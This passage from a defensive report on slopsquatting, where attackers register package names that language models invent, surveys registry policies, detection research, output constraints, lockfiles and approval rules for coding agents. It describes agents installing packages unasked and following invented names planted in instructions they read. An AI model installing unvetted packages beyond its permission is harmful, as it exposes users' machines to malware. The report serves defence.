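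Most of the replies were hostile. One participant said that invented names were the responsibility of the people who rely on models to write their code, not of PyPI. Another argued that protecting newcomers this way would encourage bad habits, and that they should learn not to run untrusted code. Both points are reasonable advice to users, but they do not justify leaving a dangerous name available for attackers to register, because users who get a wrong name from a model often will not know it is wrong.

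The objection about gatekeeping is stronger. Anyone who wants to publish a real package under one of these names now has to ask SquatGuard, whose volunteers must decide whether the request is honest. An attacker could persuade them to hand over a name. The critics also pointed out that the same risk exists for names outside the mcp- family, which SquatGuard had left alone.

Another participant said that SquatGuard was breaking PEP 541 and should have asked PyPI's administrators to prohibit the names. The participant, who said they did not speak for PyPI, had once tried a similar mass registration and received the same answer. PyPI's policy largely supports the objection, because it lists name squatting with empty or useless packages as grounds for removal. SquatGuard might reply that its packages aren't useless, since according to *mcp-clean* each one intercepts suspicious content and tries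 to clean up the coding agent's environment. That defence is awkward because it means that people who installed the package by mistake are running code that changes things on their computers.

PyPI is more lenient in practice than its policy suggests. In *Typo squatting on PyPI*, forum users had reported packages with names such as nuumpy and panadas that contained no malware. The person who handles PyPI's malware reports asked them to stop, and said that PyPI leaves most such projects alone until there is a clear sign of abuse. Unlike SquatGuard's critics, this person was speaking for PyPI. PyPI still listed mcp-verify in November 2026, six months after its release, which could mean that the administrators tolerate it or that nobody has dealt with it.

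Prohibiting the names would have been better. A prohibited name has no owner whose account an attacker could steal, and the install command fails, so the user or agent can see that something is wrong. A placeholder installs successfully. It can include an explanation of the mistake, as the Fedora contributor argued, but this only helps if somebody reads it, and a coding agent may carry on without showing it to anyone.

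### Removing malware afterwards

If an attacker does get the name, the registry has to find the malware and remove it. PyPI can quarantine a suspicious project, which stops anyone from installing it while an administrator investigates. Hopper reports that PyPI quarantined about 140 projects between August 2024 and May 2026. In 2025, its staff and volunteers closed 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but at least 160 reports took more than a day.

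These times are impressive for such a small team, but they start when somebody reports a package, not when the attacker uploads it. This matters for slopsquatting because a package under an invented name may have very few users. The react-codeshift package, for example, drew no more than four downloads a day after its first day. A malicious package with so little traffic would infect few computers each day, but few people would be likely to notice it.

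The workload is also growing. *PyCon US 2026 Packaging Summit Recap* (2026) reports Fiedler's figure of about 24,000 new packages a month, up from about 8,000, with no increase in resources. PyPI is working on automatic quarantine for projects that attract enough reports, though Hopper doesn't expect it before 2027. Automatic quarantine would shorten the wait for an administrator but would still depend on people reporting projects.

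npm relies more on automatic detection. Together with Microsoft, npm scans packages for known malicious code and also runs them to look for suspicious behaviour. This is a better fit for slopsquatting than any comparison of names, because malware behaves the same way whatever its package is called. npm does not publish how much it misses.

After a registry removes a malicious package, the name remains a danger because models may keep suggesting it. npm's placeholders keep the name occupied so that attackers can't register it. On PyPI, an administrator can prohibit the name, but when owners delete their own projects, anyone can register the names. Churilov found ten former malware names on PyPI. Their packages are gone, but the list of prohibited names isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the names are blocked or available.

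## How to check packages before installing them, and what lockfiles add

Registries cannot block every invented name, so users still have to check packages before installing them. In a typical case described in Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting: Hallucination in Coding Agents and Vibe Coding*, Park (2025) asked OpenAI's Deep Research agent for a simple web application. The code failed because a module was missing, and the agent recommended installing a package called starlette-reverse-proxy. The name looks plausible because Starlette is a real web framework, but PyPI had no such package, so the install command failed.

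### Does the package exist?

The usual advice is to look up a package's name in the registry before installing it. This adds little when the name is missing, because the install command would have failed anyway. A failed lookup is still a reason to delete the name from the code, dependency lists and agent instructions, because it becomes a threat if somebody registers it.

If the name is registered, the user can't tell from the lookup whose package it is. On 2 September 2026, Schipper looked up four names that Raj and Sahu had listed in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) as invented by models, and found a package on PyPI for each (*Slopsquatting: checking that the package exists is not a defence*). One was tabula, which formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012. Someone who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs tabula-py. Another was haystack, which searches the memory of running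 programs. The framework for building language-model applications is haystack-ai. These look like old or unrelated projects rather than attacks, but a malicious package would have passed the same lookup.

The lookup also raises false alarms when a checker takes names from Python code, because the name used to import a package can differ from the package's name in the registry. Code that contains "import cv2", for example, needs the package opencv-python. This mistake inflated Churilov's early figures. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026) found in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* that on ordinary programming tasks, every name that looked invented was either cv2 or dateutil, both of which are correct import names.

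A list of such pairs solves most of this, but the checker has to look up the original name on PyPI first. Raj and Sahu consult their list of 24 pairs only when PyPI has no package under that name. If the checker translated cv2 to opencv-python first, it would approve the real package, while "pip install cv2" would fetch whatever an attacker had published as cv2.

Schipper also checked every package that coding agents had tried to install on one computer in August 2026. Of 34 different names, only Schipper's own unpublished tool was missing from the registries. An early version of the script had mistakenly collected the words "installation", "both" and "binaries" from ordinary sentences, and all three had registry entries. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the registries are so crowded that almost any plausible word will pass a check for whether a package exists.

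*Importing Phantoms* (2025) proposes a better lookup, which compares the name with a list of packages that existed before the model's training data ended. The model can't have learned about a package published later, so a name that exists now but didn't then deserves suspicion. This check would catch an attacker who registered starlette-reverse-proxy after seeing the model invent it, but would miss one who registered it before the cutoff, perhaps because an older model had invented it too. It would also flag legitimate new packages that an agent found by searching the web.

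### Publisher, age and download count

A registry's page for a package usually shows who published it and when. Durnas considers the publisher more informative than the download count, and sees a warning sign in a supposed plugin that was registered last week and has no maintainer information. These checks are sensible, but publishers write most of the information on the page themselves. An attacker could describe starlette-reverse-proxy as an official extension and link to Starlette's real source code. PyPI marks the details it has verified, but this helps only users who look for the mark.

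A package's age is harder to fake, but attackers can publish a package and wait, and every honest package is new at first. An old package can also be the wrong one, as with tabula. Download counts are even weaker evidence, because automated mirrors inflate them and publishers can download their own packages.

Two research teams have tried combining such signals. Raj and Sahu's detector has two layers. The first checks whether the package exists on PyPI. If it does, the second assesses it with a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote, using eight features of the name and two of the package's record. If the detector flags a package, the system asks the language model to try again, and then passes the task to a larger model.

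The researchers tested the system on 300 prompts, about 105 of which were meant to make the models invent package names. The first model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced code that passed the detector on the first attempt for 62% of the prompts. Retries and the larger model raised this to 76%, though that figure includes any code with a bad package that the detector missed. The larger model failed on 71 of the 85 tasks passed to it, often because it invented the same names as the first. Both models are from the Llama family, and the researchers suggest using a model from another family as the backup.

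Half of the 179 names that the detector flagged were already on PyPI. Raj and Sahu call this their most surprising result. Schipper treats it as proof that checking whether a package exists misses half the problem, but the evidence is weaker than that, because one name, pil, accounts for 36 of the 90 flags on registered packages. The researchers also did not check whether the other packages were squats or small legitimate projects. One of them, taskgraph, belongs to Mozilla.

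The classifier also relied mostly on two features, the number of maintainers and the presence of a GitHub link. A handwritten rule using only those two did just as well. An attacker can add a GitHub link in a minute, and the researchers acknowledge that PyPI's public interface usually lists no maintainers even for real projects. They did not test the detector against attackers who fake their records.

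Hillah and colleagues give each warning a probability, so that a team can block the worst packages and send doubtful ones to a reviewer. One rule flags any package that is less than 180 days old and names no author. Its starting probability is 30%, as if the researchers had already seen ten such packages and three had been bad. If a reviewer finds that a flagged package is legitimate, the probability falls to 3/11, or about 27%. The researchers say they chose the starting numbers by judgement.

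They tested the detector on 1,734 pieces of code from six models. The 1,134 pieces written for ordinary tasks contained no invented packages, a much better result than Churilov's, perhaps because the tasks mostly called for well-known libraries. The other 600 came from prompts that asked for obscure or made-up libraries. For these, the rules about age and authorship added ten flags, all for the same two packages, and the researchers do not claim that either is malicious. The experiment shows that such rules can flag a young package with a thin record, but not that they catch malware.

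### Tools that inspect packages during installation

Several security companies sell or give away tools that automate these checks. Aikido's SafeChain, which is free and open source, intercepts npm and several similar commands and looks up each package in Aikido's database of known threats before it reaches the computer. Socket scans all of a project's packages, including those that other packages bring in, for install scripts, disguised code and other risky behaviour.

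Gooding writes that Socket can keep a malicious package with an invented name out of finished software, and Durnas recommends SafeChain for the same purpose. Gooding and Durnas work for the companies that make these tools, and neither article reports how much malware the tool catches or how often it raises a false alarm. Their claims are plausible because both companies regularly find malicious packages, but the articles don't give buyers enough evidence to compare the tools.

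A threat database can't flag a malicious package until somebody has identified it. A scanner can catch one on its first day, but only if the package contains the harmful code, and PhantomRaven's publisher kept that code on another server.

### Changing what the model writes

Another approach is to stop the model from inventing package names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* compared seven methods that leave the model's training unchanged, using eight small models and four programming languages. Without any defence, 29.7% of the recommended names were invented. The best method was retrieval, which searches the registry for packages relevant to the task and adds them to the prompt. It reduced the average to 18.1%, but it made JavaScript answers worse for seven of the eight models. Asking a model to review its own answer reduced the average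 to 25.6%, as did making it always choose the most probable word.

The researchers also told the models to install packages that did not exist. Without a defence, between 46.6% and 92.5% of the package names in the answers were invented, depending on the model and language. This can happen in practice because an agent may read an invented name in somebody else's instructions, as happened with react-codeshift. Raj and Sahu found that Llama 3.1 8B adopted only one of ten made-up names, but ten prompts are too few to compare with the 1,000 per language in the larger study.

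Coding agents that can search the web invent fewer package names than ordinary models. Park gave coding agents the ten tasks on which ordinary models had invented the most names, and the agents invented about half as many. The programming tool Cursor invented even fewer with added access to documentation and web search, but it sometimes took a JavaScript package's name from a web page and used it in Python.

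*PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes it impossible for a model to write a name after "pip install" that is not on a list of 706,618 PyPI packages. A model writes text in short pieces called tokens, and it gives every possible next token a probability. PackMonitor sets the probability to zero for any token that could not lead to a listed name, then divides each remaining probability by their total so that they add up to 1. If the list contained only requests and rich, a model that had written "re" could only continue towards requests, and it could not stop before the name was complete.

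In tests of PackMonitor on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of invented names fell to zero, and answers took between 7% and 28% longer. The zero was guaranteed by design, because the researchers checked the names against the same list that PackMonitor uses. Scores on a standard programming test did not change, but that test involves writing short functions rather than install commands, so PackMonitor was unlikely to have much effect on it. PackMonitor does not yet cover files that list a project's dependencies, and it can force the model to choose a real package that is wrong for the task.

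In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) retrain the model instead. The model answers programming questions, and a program checks the package names in its answers against a copy of PyPI's list. Training then makes the real names more likely and the invented ones less likely, while keeping the rest of the text close to the model's earlier output. When a question no longer produces invented names, the model rewords it and the process continues.

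The rate of invented names fell from 21.2% to 2.6% in a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27.8% to 6.1% in one with 16 billion. The smaller model's average score on programming tests rose slightly, and the larger one's fell from 77.4% to 73.2%. The researchers trained the models on only 20 questions and tested them on 40 rewordings of those questions. The improvement held when the wording changed, but the results don't show how well it carries over to new tasks.

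An attacker who registers the name first defeats both methods. Once starlette-reverse-proxy is on PyPI, it will be on PackMonitor's list after the next update, and the model will be able to write it. Retraining is worse, because the program will treat the name as real and teach the model to recommend it. *LLM Ghostbusters* points this out and says that developers must check the registry list for such packages before training. PackMonitor also accepts a custom list, so a company could allow only packages that its staff had approved, which would keep the attacker's package out unless someone approved it.

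### What a lockfile records

A lockfile records exactly which packages a project installed, so that the next installation can repeat it. In Python, a requirements file can do this job. If a developer had installed the attacker's package and then locked it, the entry might look like this, with the hash shortened:

```
starlette-reverse-proxy==0.1.0 --hash=sha256:3f7a...
```

The entry starts with the package's name. The two equals signs mean that pip must install only version 0.1.0. "sha256" names the method for calculating the hash, a string of characters used to identify the file's exact contents. Changing a single byte of the file gives a completely different hash. An entry often has several hashes, because a package may have separate files for different operating systems.

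npm's lockfile, package-lock.json, has similar entries. Each begins with the folder in which npm puts the package, followed by "version" for the exact version, "resolved" for the address from which npm downloaded the file, and "integrity" for the hash.

The developer also has to use a command that enforces the lockfile. `pip install --require-hashes -r requirements.txt` refuses any download whose hash doesn't match and any package, including dependencies, that has no hash in the list. `npm ci` installs what the lockfile lists and stops if the lockfile disagrees with the project's own list of dependencies. The more familiar `npm install` can add new packages to the lockfile, so it doesn't give the same protection.

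These commands protect repeat installations. If an attacker takes over a package and publishes a malicious new version, a project with a lockfile keeps the old one. If another registry offers a different file under the same name and version, the hash won't match. An automated build will also fail if an agent adds a new package only to the list of dependencies.

None of this helps with the first installation. When a developer first installs starlette-reverse-proxy, the package manager has no earlier hash to compare, so it records the hash of the malware. Every colleague and server that uses the lockfile then installs the same malware. The package does appear as a new entry in the lockfile when colleagues review the change, but lockfiles are often thousands of lines long, and many reviewers skip them.

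### Waiting periods and limits on agents

Package managers can also block recently uploaded releases. npm's min-release-age setting takes a number of days, and pnpm, an alternative JavaScript package manager, has a similar setting. pip's "--uploaded-prior-to" option ignores files uploaded after a given date. With a limit of seven days, an install of starlette-reverse-proxy would fail for the first week after the attacker uploaded it, giving scanners and registry staff time to find the malware.

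A waiting period works best against malicious versions of popular packages, which many people examine soon after release. A package with an invented name may have only a few users, so it is more likely to go unnoticed until the waiting period ends, and the attacker can hold the name for free. Waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes exceptions. It is still worth doing because the developer doesn't have to judge each package.

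Coding agents need a further limit because they can install a package before anybody has seen its name. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can run pip by itself in automatic mode. Durnas recommends treating installation by an agent as a privileged operation that needs explicit permission. One convenient rule is to let the agent install packages already listed in the lockfile and require a person to approve any new ones.

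Requiring approval helps only if the person checks the package properly. In Durnas's example, an agent asks to install unused-imports, and a developer who sees that the name resembles the right one will probably agree. Running agents in an isolated environment without passwords or access keys is therefore also sensible, because it limits the damage from a mistaken approval.

### Names of private packages

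Companies have an additional problem because a package can be real but missing from the public registry. Suppose a company keeps version 1.2.0 of a package, acme-utils, on a private registry, and an attacker publishes version 99.0.0 of acme-utils on the public registry. If the company's package manager searches both registries and takes the highest version, it will install the attacker's package. This attack is called dependency confusion. In 2021 the researcher Alex Birsan described using it to run code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple and Microsoft.

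Nesbitt has suggested that attackers could use language models to get private package names without searching for them. A model may have learned a private name from leaked code, or may generate one that a company happens to use. An attacker who registers many such names would hit some companies without knowing which. The model might also suggest the name to the company's programmers, who would have good reason to trust a name their company already uses. Nesbitt described this as speculative and knew of no real case.

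The defence is the same whether the name came from a leak or a model. On npm, a company can put its packages under its own scope, as in @acme/utils, and configure npm to fetch that scope from the private registry. For Python, the company should point pip at a single registry that it controls and that never looks up private names on public registries. Adding the private registry with pip's "--extra-index-url" option is dangerous because pip then gives both registries equal priority. Since a model may leave out the scope, the company may also want to register the unscoped name acme-utils on npm.

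| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Looking the name up in the registry | Names that nobody has registered | Malicious or unrelated packages under the name |
| Comparing it with packages from before the model's training cutoff | Names that attackers registered later | Names that attackers registered earlier |
| Publisher, age and downloads | New packages with thin or odd records | Patient attackers and convincing false details |
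| Scanning during installation | Known malware and suspicious code | New malware that hides its code or fetches it later |
| Restricting the model's output | Names that are not on the list | Listed malicious packages and wrong choices |
| Retraining the model | Many of the names it used to invent | Names that attackers registered before training |
| Lockfile with enforced hashes | Changed files and unexpected new versions | Malware in the first installation |
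| Waiting period | Malware that somebody finds within the period | Malware that stays unnoticed for longer |
| Human approval of an agent's installs | Names that the reviewer recognises as wrong | Plausible names that the reviewer accepts |
| Scopes and a fixed registry | Public copies of private packages | Public packages with invented names |
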